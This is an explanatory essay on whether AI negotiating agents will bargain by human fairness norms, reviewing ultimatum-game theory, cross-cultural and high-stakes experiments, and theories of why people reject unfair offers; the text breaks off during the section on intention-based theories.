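# Will AI agents bargain by human fairness norms?

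## What is a bargaining norm, and how does the ultimatum game measure one?

In bargaining, two sides decide how to divide a gain that neither can have without the other's agreement, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a car or a union and an employer over a wage. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied bargaining with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The game became famous because people reject low offers at their own expense. Some people and firms now use language models to bargain for them. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write offers, arguments and refusals. To ask whether they will bargain by human notions of fairness, we first need to know what such a notion is and how an experimenter could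 detect it.

A bargaining norm is a shared expectation about which splits and tactics are acceptable, backed by refusal or some other sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, in which people follow a norm when they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence of a norm. Brushing one's teeth in the morning isn't a norm by this definition, since people would do it whatever others expected. A norm can also exist where hardly anyone acts on it. The encyclopedia's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share the catch, which suggests that they still recognised a duty to share.

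Bargainers need norms mostly because many divisions would work and the two sides have to agree on one. They usually settle on what the economist H. Peyton Young, in *Conventional Contracts* (1998), calls a "conventional" contract, meaning one that each side expects the other to insist on. An equal split is the obvious candidate, but there are others. In *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which groups of six people, as buyers, played 50 rounds against a computerised seller. Buyer and seller each demanded a share of 17 units, an odd number so that nobody could ask for exactly half. Each got what they had demanded if the two demands were compatible, and nothing otherwise. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers came to demand the same amount for four rounds running. That amount ranged from 9 to 14 units, so groups playing nearly the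 same game settled on quite different norms.

### The rules and the equilibria

The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to a single offer. The proposer names a split, and the responder can only accept or reject it. The players are usually strangers who will not meet again.

Suppose both players care only about their own money, the sum is $10, and the responder plans to accept $4 or more and reject anything less. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly $4, because a lower offer would be rejected and a higher one would leave the proposer with less. The responder can't do better than accept that offer. Neither player can gain by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works if the responder's minimum is $1, $9 or any other amount, so every split of the $10 can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium.

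Most of these equilibria depend on a threat that the responder never has to carry out. If the proposer did offer $1, a responder who cares only about money would take it rather than get nothing. The threat to reject is therefore not credible, meaning that the proposer has no reason to believe it. Game theorists exclude these equilibria by requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. An equilibrium that meets this requirement is called subgame perfect.

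Backward induction finds the ultimatum game's subgame perfect equilibrium by starting from the last decision and working back. Osborne (2004) goes through the steps in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. The responder moves last and accepts any positive offer. An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, so the responder can either accept every offer or reject only zero. If the responder accepts every offer, the proposer offers zero. If the responder rejects only zero, and money is perfectly divisible, the proposer has no best offer, because half of any positive offer would also be accepted and would cost less. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. When the smallest unit is a cent, there is also a subgame perfect equilibrium with an offer of one cent, so the responder gets at most one cent in either case.

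People play differently. In the first experiment, with economics students in Cologne, proposers asked for about two thirds of the sum on average, and responders rejected almost a fifth of the offers. The students may have cared about fairness as well as money, which would make their refusals credible. But Osborne points out that a proposer who knows how much the responder cares about fairness will never make an offer that will be rejected. To produce rejections, a model needs responders who differ in how much they care and proposers who don't know how much their own responder does.

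In a hypothetical game, a proposer has $10 to split and must guess which offers the responder will accept, knowing only how often responders in general accept each one.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.20 | $9 | $1.80 |
| $2 | 0.50 | $8 | $4.00 |
| $3 | 0.80 | $7 | $5.60 |
| $4 | 0.95 | $6 | $5.70 |
| $5 | 1.00 | $5 | $5.00 |

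A proposer who cares only about money offers $4, so an offer that looks decent can be entirely self-interested. Offering $5 lowers the proposer's expected payoff by 70 cents. The proposer might do this out of generosity, but might equally dislike risk or have made a poor guess about what responders will accept.

The dictator game helps separate generosity from fear of rejection. The proposer divides the same money, but the responder cannot reject the split, so the selfish proposer's offer falls from $4 to zero. If someone gives $2 as dictator and offers $4 as proposer, very roughly $2 of the offer reflects generosity and the other $2 reflects caution. The estimate is rough because people also give less as dictators when nobody can tell who they are. Osborne discusses a variant called the impunity game, in which the responder can still turn the money down but the proposer keeps their share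 regardless. Refusing hurts only the responder, so comparing this game with the ultimatum game shows how far responders reject in order to hurt the proposer.

### Two ways to measure a responder

An experimenter can show the responder an actual offer and record the answer, or ask beforehand for a minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share the responder will take, and apply it to whatever offer arrives. Asking for a minimum yields far more data because one answer covers every possible offer, while a response to an actual offer covers only that offer. But it assumes that anyone who accepts $4 would also accept $6, so it misses refusals in some gift-giving societies, where people turn down offers for being too large.

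Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found that responders accept more often when they see a real offer than when they commit to answers in advance, although in theory the two methods should agree. In their online experiment, 78 responders played for a share of 50 cents. Half saw the real offer, and half committed in advance to an answer for every offer. Acceptance was about 20 percentage points higher with real offers. In a laboratory experiment with 418 people and €1 at stake, some of whom stated a single minimum acceptable offer, the gap was 18 points after controlling for the size of the offer. It grew to 27 points when the instructions said "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "respondent".

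Their explanation is that the methods are equivalent for money but not for everything else a person cares about. Somebody who writes down "nothing under $4" may enjoy having taken a stand, and gives up money only if a lower offer arrives. Feelings could also have the opposite effect. Aina and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment around the idea that a responder has to see a greedy offer before being frustrated by it. If so, responders should reject real offers more often, not less. Judging by Chen and Schonger's results, if frustration has this effect, something else usually outweighs it.

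Researchers have used both methods with language models. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the model is told how many of 100 tokens another participant has offered it, and answers "Accept" or "Reject". In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), it must state the least it would accept out of $100, as a whole number. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) infers a threshold from repeated accept-or-reject decisions. It ran each configuration 100 times, with the model set to vary its answers, and defined the threshold as the lowest offer the model accepted more than half the time.

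These quantities are different but easy to confuse. If a model accepted offers at the rates in the invented table, its threshold by the more-than-half rule would be $3. If the same rates came from a crowd of people with fixed minimums, the average minimum would be about $2.55, but the best offer to make to that crowd would be $4. Given how much human answers shifted when the method or two words changed, a model's stated minimum is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real offer.

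Both methods record behaviour but not expectations, so neither observes a norm directly. Some experimenters therefore measure expectations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game by Bicchieri and Chavez in which proposers could split $10 equally, keep $8, or flip a coin to decide between those two splits. Most players believed that most others would consider both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders could see whether they had used it. When responders could not tell, proposers could choose to keep $8 without being found out, and this became the most common choice even though players' views of what was fair had not changed.

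Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used another such method to study norms for machines. They paid participants for guessing how most other participants would rate the appropriateness of each action, which measures the shared view rather than each person's own. Among 1,153 people in the UK, an equal split was rated the most appropriate choice in the dictator game, whether a person made it or a language model made it for a person. Among 1,505 people in the US, rejecting an offer was rated no less appropriate when a language model did it. People therefore seem to hold bargaining norms for machines and to accept machines as enforcers of them, but these findings don't show whether machines follow those norms.

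### From a single offer to haggling

Most negotiations involve more than one offer, and describing them takes a few more terms. The reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Suppose a seller will accept $60 or more for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $100 (these figures are also invented). The surplus, the total gain from a deal, is $40, and the price determines how they split it. At $80, each gains $20. Each side's outside option is what it can get if the talks fail. If the buyer can get the same bicycle elsewhere for $90, the buyer's reservation price drops to $90 and the surplus to $30.

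In the ultimatum game, both players' outside options are zero, so the surplus is the whole sum. Both players know this, so the responder can easily recognize an unfair offer. Hagglers seldom know the other side's reservation price. A buyer who would have paid $100 and pays $95 gains $5, but can't tell whether the total surplus was $10 or $40. A norm of equal division is hard to enforce when only one side knows the size of the surplus. Haggling also allows counteroffers, and Osborne notes that when the responder can make one, the predicted outcome is sometimes much less one-sided.

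### How a language model becomes a negotiator

A model's bargaining habits could come from several sources, starting with its training on text. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which includes haggling, complaints about stingy offers and published papers on the ultimatum game. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) considered whether models were just repeating those papers, and judged from the reasons the models wrote that this played little or no part.

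Alignment training comes next and makes the model helpful, polite and safe, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this stage caused the hyper-fair offers, those above half the sum, that several of their models made. Their suspicion is reasonable but unconfirmed, because they did not test the same model before and after alignment training.

A developer may then add payoff training, which is reinforcement learning where the reward is the value of the deal the agent gets. The model bargains repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more. The reward favours fairness only where unfairness loses deals. A firm can also skip this stage and use an ordinary chat model as its negotiator.

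The last factor is the instructions of the principal, the person or firm the agent bargains for. These can matter a great deal, even when they don't specify tactics. The larger of two Llama models (Meta's language models) proposed giving another AI about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself, and about 20 percent when it was advising a person.

### Four things human evidence might predict

People who say that human experiments do or don't predict how AI negotiators will behave may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

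The claim that AI agents bargain by human norms may be about average behaviour. Human proposers offer a little over 40 percent on average. The six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested had average offers of between 7.5 and 68 percent, and the mean of those six averages is 40 percent. That mean closely matches the human average, but it is almost no help to a firm about to deploy one of the six, because the models differ so much. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment on five consumer chatbots, and all of them offered between 30 and 47 percent. This is better evidence because each model falls within the human range on its own.

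People also differ in the lowest offer they will accept, and in the invented table this variety raises the selfish offer to $4. If every responder were a copy of one model that accepted $3 but nothing less, the proposer would offer $3, keep $7 and never be refused. Real responders that share a model may behave somewhat like this. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 runs of each question and cut the number to 50 because the answers varied so little. Models differ a lot from each other, but a single popular model could be used in a million negotiations with much the same threshold in each.

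A third meaning is that a model adjusts to changed conditions when people would. People offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other side can reject the offer, than in the dictator game, where it can't. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models and found that only five did the same. Any of the other five could match the human average in one game and still not raise its offer when the other side can reject it.

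Finally, people may mean the cause of the behaviour. Araujo and Uhlig read the reasons their models gave for generous offers and found that many treated fairness as a way of avoiding rejection. They warn that such reasons don't reliably show how a model reached its offer. Still, the cause would be the most useful thing to know, because it determines how a model behaves when circumstances change. If a model offers half because it expects lower offers to fail, it should offer less once it meets responders who accept anything. But if it offers half because people in its training text do, it may go on doing so with these responders, at its principal's expense.

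## How do people in different societies split money, and what do they reject?

Most data on the ultimatum game come from university students playing for small sums. Werner Güth began the first experiment after winning 1,000 German marks for research at a 1977 workshop. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that he wanted the simplest strategic model of bargaining and wanted to avoid the face-to-face talks of earlier experiments, in which attraction or prior acquaintance could affect the result.

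In a study Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982, 21 pairs of students divided either 4 or 10 marks. The economist Armin Falk's lecture notes, *Bargaining experiments*, report an average offer of 37 percent, with 7 of the 21 proposers offering exactly half. When the students played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

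Later experiments gave broadly similar figures. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 percent and a rejection rate of 16 percent. The rejection rate is low because proposers rarely make low offers, but students reject an offer of 20 percent about half the time.

Some game theorists thought that students would play the equilibrium once they understood the game. In 1985 Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had pairs bargain over 100 pence. The responder could reject the first offer and propose a new split, but only 25 pence would then remain. In equilibrium, two selfish players settle at once on about 25 pence for the responder. First-time proposers mostly offered 50, but when people who had been responders became proposers, their most common offer was 25. Falk points to a flaw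 in the instructions, which told the students in capital letters that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings.

Güth and Tietz then tried more extreme versions. When a rejection destroyed 90 percent of the money, the theory predicted a first offer of 10 percent, but proposers offered an average of 24 percent in their first game and 33 percent in their second. When a rejection destroyed only 10 percent, the theory predicted a first offer of 90 percent, but proposers offered 30 percent and then 41 percent. In both versions, experience brought offers closer to an equal split. Experience doesn't always have this effect, as the second week in Cologne shows, but it also didn't reliably make students behave like the selfish players the theory assumes.

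Equal splits are common partly because neither player has done anything to earn the money. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much as responders, and hardly anyone split the money equally. Offers were around a third, roughly in proportion to what each side had paid. Proposers who win their role in a quiz also offer less, and responders accept less from them. Students therefore seem to consider an equal split fair when nobody has a better claim, but they readily accept other splits when somebody does.

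### Four cities

In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) compared how students in four countries bargained. To reduce the chance that differences between countries came from the translation, the currency or the person running the session, the team used the same experimenters, checked the translations by translating them twice, and had students bargain over an amount of experimental currency worth about $10, with equal purchasing power in each country. They also ran a market version in which several proposers competed to have one responder accept their offer.

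In the market version, all four cities ended up at the equilibrium, where the responder gets nearly everything. In a related experiment, nine proposers competed to split $10 with a responder, and even at the start the average offer was $8.90. The winning proposer accepts a share so small that many people would reject it as responders in the ordinary game.

The bargaining game did not reach the equilibrium in any of the four cities. In the first round, the most common offer was half in all of them. By the tenth round, it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana but had fallen to between 40 and 45 percent in Tokyo and to 40 percent in Jerusalem. The market game had produced similar results in all four cities, so the translation and the experimenters probably don't explain these differences.

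Responders in Jerusalem were the most likely to accept any given offer up to 60 percent, followed by those in Tokyo. Proposers in Jerusalem also made the lowest offers, but this needn't be a sign of tougher bargaining. They may have learned that 40 percent was enough to be accepted.

In their meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found differences between regions of the world in how responders behaved, but not in how proposers did. With one exception, the usual measures of national culture did not explain these differences. Someone who knew only the student experiments could reasonably have concluded that people everywhere offer 40 to 50 percent and that culture matters only a little.

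### What higher stakes change

Rejecting a $2 offer costs a responder little, so economists tried larger sums. Offers changed very little. Slonim and Roth (1998) multiplied the stakes by 25 in Slovakia, from 60 to 1,500 crowns. By Falk's figures, 75 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum at the low stakes and 69 percent were at the high stakes, while offers below a quarter of the sum rose from 0.4 to 8 percent of the total. When Hoffman, McCabe and Smith raised the stakes from $10 to $100 in the United States, the share of offers between 40 and 50 percent fell from 83 to 74 percent. Some responders rejected as much as $30.

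Rejections at high stakes are harder to study because proposers seldom make low offers for responders to refuse. In Indonesia, Cameron raised the sum to $100 when annual output per person was $670, and found no effect on rejections. Slonim and Roth got more data by having each person play ten rounds, and found that responders rejected less often when the stakes were higher. Andersen and colleagues (2011) designed their experiment to produce many low offers, used much larger sums than anyone before them, and found that rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. The pooled results of Oosterbeek and colleagues also show fewer rejections and slightly lower offers for larger sums.

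The amount of money at stake thus seems to have little effect on what share people consider fair, but a considerable effect on whether they will give up their share to reject an unfair offer. Someone who rejects 20 percent of $10 might well accept 20 percent of a year's income and still resent the offer.

Cameron also ran the game without paying anyone, and found less generous offers and more rejections. Language models play for imaginary money too, so the closest human comparison may be people who know they won't be paid, but most of the well-known averages come from people who were paid.

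### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game among the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 percent on average, and their most common offer was 15 percent. Responders rejected only one of 21 offers, although more than three quarters were below 30 percent. Henrich repeated the procedure with graduate students in Los Angeles who, like the Machiguenga, knew him personally, and they offered 48 percent on average.

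Twelve field researchers then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies to find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results for 564 pairs. Each pair played once, anonymously, for at least a day's local wage. The table shows nine of the groups, and its last column counts only offers of 20 percent or less.

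| Group | Livelihood | Mean offer | Rejected | Low offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | Forest farming | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Forest farming | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Forest farming | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and farming | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
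| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and farming | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Aché, Paraguay | Farming and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whaling and trade | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 3 of 8 (invented offers) |

The Quichua, the Tsimane, the Aché and ten pairs of Kazakh herders in Mongolia rejected no offers. This doesn't mean much for the Aché, because most of their offers were close to half. But 57 percent of the offers among the Quichua and 47 percent among the Tsimane were for 30 percent of the money or less. The Hadza rejected nearly a quarter of all offers.

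Unlike students, responders in about half the societies behaved more or less as the theory of selfish players predicts. Proposers did not fit the theory in any society, and the smallest possible offer was not common anywhere.

#### Refusing more than half

The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half. Henrich and colleagues attribute this to local gift-giving customs. In these villages, as in much of Melanesia, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at a bad time or in the form of political support. People with unpaid debts lose status, so people often turn down large gifts they didn't ask for. An offer above half from an anonymous stranger creates no such debt, but people who grew up with the custom may respond to it the same way.

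Students occasionally reject hyper-fair offers (those of more than half) too, though Güth and Kocher describe both the offers and the refusals as rare. We don't know how the whalers of Lamalera would have responded to such offers. Their proposers offered more than half on average, but the researcher showed responders invented offers of 10 to 50 percent instead of the real ones.

#### Generous or cautious?

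Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most money in groups where responders had rejected enough low offers to make an estimate possible. The average offer was above this amount in all of these groups, though only slightly among the Hadza and among Sangu farmers in Tanzania.

Dislike of risk does not explain the gap. In some societies, the researchers found that proposers would have had to dislike risk to an implausible degree. The least extreme of these cases was the Shona of Zimbabwe, who would have had to value an even chance of winning $9 at only 4 cents. When the researchers measured attitudes to risk directly in two other societies, they found that people liked gambling.

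Proposers' uncertainty about what responders would accept explains the offers better. The researchers resampled their data a thousand times to see how high the most profitable offer for a selfish proposer could plausibly be. Among the Machiguenga, the highest estimate was 25 percent and the average actual offer was 26 percent. Among the Orma, the highest estimate was 40 percent and the average offer was 43 percent. Proposers may have had a fair idea of where rejections started and offered slightly more to be safe.

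But caution can't fully explain the offers, since people also gave money away in the dictator game, where nobody could refuse it. The Orma gave 31 percent, the Hadza 20 and the Tsimane 32. Students most often give nothing, but few or none of the people in these groups did. The Tsimane gave nearly as much in the dictator game as they offered in the ultimatum game, which fits with their responders never rejecting an offer. The Hadza gave only 60 percent of what they offered in the ultimatum game, and their responders did reject offers.

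#### Were people playing the experimenters' game?

Some players may have misunderstood the rules. This probably adds noise, but it seems unlikely to explain why the Quichua offered 25 percent and their neighbours the Achuar 43 percent under the same researcher and the same instructions. Most researchers tested people beforehand and left out those who had trouble. Among the Mapuche of Chile, researchers ranked players by how well they grasped the strategy and the arithmetic, and neither ability predicted offers. Hadza women who understood the game faster did offer more, but they also tended to live in larger camps, where women offered more anyway. Schooling made little consistent difference in any society.

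A related worry is that people understood the rules but took the game for something familiar. Henrich's team agrees that this happened and regards it as a finding. The clearest case comes from another experiment, in which people contributed to a common pot that the experimenter then increased and shared out. The Orma immediately called it the *harambee* game, after the local collections for schools and roads. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma gave more in the experiment. Wealth made no difference in the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not associate with a harambee.

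Play in the ultimatum game also parallels everyday sharing. Whalers in Lamalera divide each catch into fixed parts for the crew, the sailmaker and others in the community. Aché hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, and the meat is shared equally among the other households. Hadza hunters share because they fear gossip and exclusion, and some wait until dark to sneak meat into camp. Both the Aché and the Hadza have lived by foraging, yet their results in the game were near opposite ends of the range.

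These parallels are persuasive, but the anthropologists drew many of them after seeing the results, and one can find a parallel for almost any result in a detailed enough ethnography. The researcher who worked with the Aché also explained the rules by comparing the game to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, and some of the Aché's generosity may come from that comparison.

Procedures also differed in whether researchers gathered everyone together or went from house to house, and in whether they paid a fee for taking part. Henrich and colleagues report that identical procedures still produced average offers of 26 percent among the Machiguenga, 34 percent among the Mapuche and 48 percent in Los Angeles. Changing the procedure in student experiments seldom shifts offers that much. Presenting the proposer as a monopolist who sets a price, for instance, moves the average by about 10 percent of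 the sum. Henrich and colleagues concede that differences between experimenters could still account for some of the variation.

### Markets, religion and community size

Across the 15 societies, average offers varied with how far people's livelihood depended on cooperating with others outside the immediate family, and with market integration, which the team combined with settlement size and political complexity into a single index. Together, these two measures accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. A proposer's age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not predict offers.

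The fitted equation predicts a society's offer as 26.1 percent, plus 2.1 points for each step on the cooperation scale and 1.2 points for each step on the market index. The Machiguenga score 1 on cooperation and 4.5 on the market index, which gives a prediction of 34 percent, but they offered 26. Lamalera scores 7 and 9, which gives 52 percent, and the actual offer was 57. The equation ranks the two societies correctly but underestimates the gap between them.

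To score the societies on several measures, including dependence on markets, the field researchers stood in a line and swapped places with their neighbours until each was satisfied that the societies were in the right order. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that this method was subjective, and that they can't tell whether markets make people fairer or whether fair-minded people find it easier to build markets.

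*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports a second project, which used better measures and covered ten new populations and five from the first. It measured market integration as the percentage of a household's calories that it bought, averaged over the community. This ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 in Accra and rural Missouri. The 2,148 participants played the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a third-party punishment game, all with standard instructions and a day's local wage at stake. In the last game, a bystander could give up some money to fine a proposer who had been stingy with somebody else.

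A 20-percentage-point increase in market integration was associated with offers 3.4 points higher in the dictator game and about 2 points higher in each of the other two games. Following Christianity or Islam instead of a local religion was associated with offers about 10 points higher in the ultimatum game and 6 points higher in the dictator game, although the dictator game estimate is imprecise. The predicted ultimatum offer is 20 points higher in a community that buys all its food and follows a world religion than in one that buys no food and follows a local religion. That difference is most of the range in average offers across the 15 populations, which ran from 25 to 51 percent.

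The market result is stronger than the religion result. It held when the team compared populations only within the same continent, but the effect of religion on offers disappeared. About 89 percent of participants followed a world religion, and the rest lived in a handful of places, so the effect of religion is hard to separate from other features of those places. The team calls any conclusion about religion tentative.

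The results from New Guinea don't fit the market pattern well. The Au bought only 1 percent of their calories but still made fairly high offers, as they had in the first project. The team found the same among the Sursurunga, a second New Guinean people it added. Market integration explained 52 percent of the variation in average dictator offers across all populations, and 71 percent with the Au left out. Markets may well encourage fair offers to strangers, but gift-giving customs apparently can too.

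#### Who punishes?

Responders in the second project said in advance which offers they would reject, so the team could work out each person's minimum acceptable offer. A 2006 analysis of these experiments found some willingness to punish unequal splits in every population, though far more in some than in others. Henrich and colleagues later found that this willingness grew with community size. With other variables held at their averages, their model predicts that the most common minimum acceptable offer is zero in a community of 50 people and half the money in a community of 5,000.

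They had expected this because in a small community, word gets around about people who behave badly, and others can stop helping them. Reputation works less well among thousands of people who don't know each other, so somebody has to punish bad behavior at a loss to themselves. Market integration did not increase punishment. In the ultimatum game, it was associated with lower minimum acceptable offers, but only when the model also included community size. Market integration seems to raise what people offer but not the minimum they will accept.

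The philosopher Francesco Guala raised a more basic doubt in 2012, when he found little evidence that individuals outside the laboratory give up something of their own to punish others, as they do in these games. Small societies mostly keep order through gossip, ridicule, avoidance and collective decisions, which demand very little of each person. The field results partly support him, since the Hadza share meat for fear of gossip and exclusion, and people in the smallest communities in the second project were the least willing to pay to punish others.

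Guala's point seriously weakens any claim that the games show how societies enforce cooperation. It weakens claims about bargaining less, because it is common for people to refuse a bad offer even when they lose by it, as when a seller gives up a sale rather than accept an insulting price.

#### One people, many villages

If market integration makes people fairer, it should do so within societies as well as between them, but the first project found little sign of an effect within societies. Wage labour was unrelated to ultimatum offers in six of the seven groups where researchers looked, the exception being the Orma. Among the Tsimane, a village's distance along the river from the market town of San Borja did not predict its offers, although the village a person lived in was the best predictor of that person's offer.

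Offers differed in the same way among Hadza camps, averaging 40 percent in the largest camp and 27 percent in the smaller ones, although people often move between camps. Lamba and Mace later compared villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, and found differences about as large as those between the societies in Henrich's project. They argued that local demography and ecology could produce variation that others had attributed to culture.

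Their finding complicates the comparisons between societies. No population in the second project contributed more than four communities to the ultimatum game, and several contributed only one. If villages of the same people differ that much, some of the apparent difference between, say, the Samburu and the Shuar may only reflect which villages the researchers visited. This doesn't refute the market result, which is based on community averages and has held up with new samples. But it does make general claims about a single people, such as "the Tsimane accept low offers," less certain.

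Individuals also vary a great deal around these averages. In the first project, a proposer's society accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers. In the second, market integration, religion and all the other measured characteristics together accounted for 14 percent in the ultimatum game.

### What a prediction about machines could rest on

The familiar figures, that people offer 40 percent and reject offers of 20 percent half the time, describe students and other adults in industrial societies. An AI agent that matched these figures would be bargaining like those people, but one that accepted every offer would also be within the human range, because the Tsimane accepted every offer. Anyone comparing AI agents with humans therefore has to specify which people they mean, or nearly any behaviour will count as a match.

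In every society studied, most proposers offer well above the minimum, even where responders accept almost anything. Higher offers are more likely to be accepted, except in a few places where accepting a large gift creates an obligation. People within any one group disagree about which offers are acceptable.

People also adjust predictably to the situation. Students offer less when the responder can't refuse or when they have earned the role of proposer. They offer nearly everything when several of them compete for one responder's acceptance. When the stakes rise, offers hardly change and responders reject less often. Most of this evidence comes from students, so its scope is limited, but each effect is easy to test on AI agents.

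## Why do people reject unfair offers, and what does each theory predict for a machine?

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 either gets something worth $2 from refusing or is making a mistake. Some explanations concern what the responder wants, such as equality or revenge, and others concern how people came to refuse low offers. Several can be true together. For instance, someone may refuse out of anger, and people may be prone to anger because a reputation for toughness benefits them.

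In each explanation, something sustains people's rejection of unfair offers, and an AI agent may lack it. This section applies the explanations to three hypothetical agents. An imitator answers as people in its training text would in a similar-looking situation. A one-off maximizer does whatever earns the most money in a single encounter that no future partner will hear about. A maximizer with a record also pursues only money, but future partners can see which offers it has made, accepted and refused. The predictions for these agents are deductions from the theories, not observations of real systems.

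A machine that maximizes its own payoff in a one-off game accepts any positive offer, whichever theory of human behaviour is right. The theories differ on what it should offer people.

### Dislike of inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people care only about money and others also dislike unequal outcomes. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the player's utility is:

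U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

Here a is how much the player dislikes being behind, and b is how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a and lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a b of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which seems implausible.

Suppose the proposer offers a share s, less than half, of a sum of 1. The proposer would keep 1 − s and so end up 1 − 2s ahead of the responder. Accepting gives the responder a utility of s − a(1 − 2s), while rejecting gives zero because both players get nothing. The responder accepts if s − a(1 − 2s) is at least zero, so the minimum acceptable offer is a/(1 + 2a).

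| Dislike of being behind (a) | Minimum acceptable share | Loss to the proposer that justifies giving up $1 | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any positive offer | none is large enough | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | $3.00 | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | $2.00 | 30% |
| 4 | 44% | $1.25 | 10% |

The minimum acceptable offer stays below half, however large a becomes. A selfish proposer who faces this population does best by offering a third. Because 90 percent of responders accept that offer, the proposer's expected payoff is 60 percent of the sum. Offering a quarter yields only 45 percent, because 40 percent of responders refuse it. If Fehr and Schmidt's description of the population is correct, a machine that maximizes its payoff in a single game should therefore offer people about a third.

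Fehr and Schmidt chose these population shares to match ultimatum game results, so the match is no evidence for the theory. Better evidence comes from other games. When several proposers compete for one responder, the theory predicts that the responder gets everything, however much the proposers dislike inequality. A proposer who declines to outbid the others can't prevent an unequal outcome and ends up on the losing side of it. Competition among responders has a similar effect, because refusing an offer produces equality only if every other responder refuses too. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere had one proposer face five responders, any of whom could accept the offer. By the fifth round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept nothing.

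The theory is less accurate for the dictator game, where it predicts that people give either half or nothing. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 percent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt can fix this by assuming that each extra dollar of advantage bothers people more than the last, but this makes the formula more complicated.

Two findings from the cross-cultural and high-stakes experiments also fit the theory poorly. The minimum acceptable offer is a fixed share of the sum, so someone who refuses 20 percent of $10 should also refuse 20 percent of $10,000, yet rejections become rare when the stakes are very high. Because b is below 1, nobody should refuse an offer of more than half, but some villagers in New Guinea did.

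Bolton and Ockenfels published a rival theory in 2000, in which people care about their own money and about how their share of the total compares with an equal share. With two players, the theories are hard to tell apart, since both predict that the smallest offer people will accept is below half and differs from person to person. The theories differ when three players get, for example, $10, $5 and $0. Bolton and Ockenfels predict that the middle player won't object, because $5 is exactly a third of the total. Fehr and Schmidt's formula subtracts something for each of the $5 gaps between the middle player and the other two. Bolton and Ockenfels also don't specify how people trade money against fairness, so a large enough sum can outweigh an unfair share. This lets their theory handle high stakes better but makes its predictions less precise.

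An agent that imitated inequality-averse people would refuse a low offer even if the proposer had no other choice. An agent that maximized its own payoff, and was known to accept even a cent, would still get some equal offers in the population that Fehr and Schmidt assume, because 40 percent of those people dislike getting more than the other player so much that they offer half to anyone.

### Punishing bad intentions

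In Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory, people respond to the intention behind an action as well as its result. They are kind to those who mean well and hurt those who mean them harm. So an offer of $2 out of $10 may be an insult or a favour, depending on what else the proposer could have offered.

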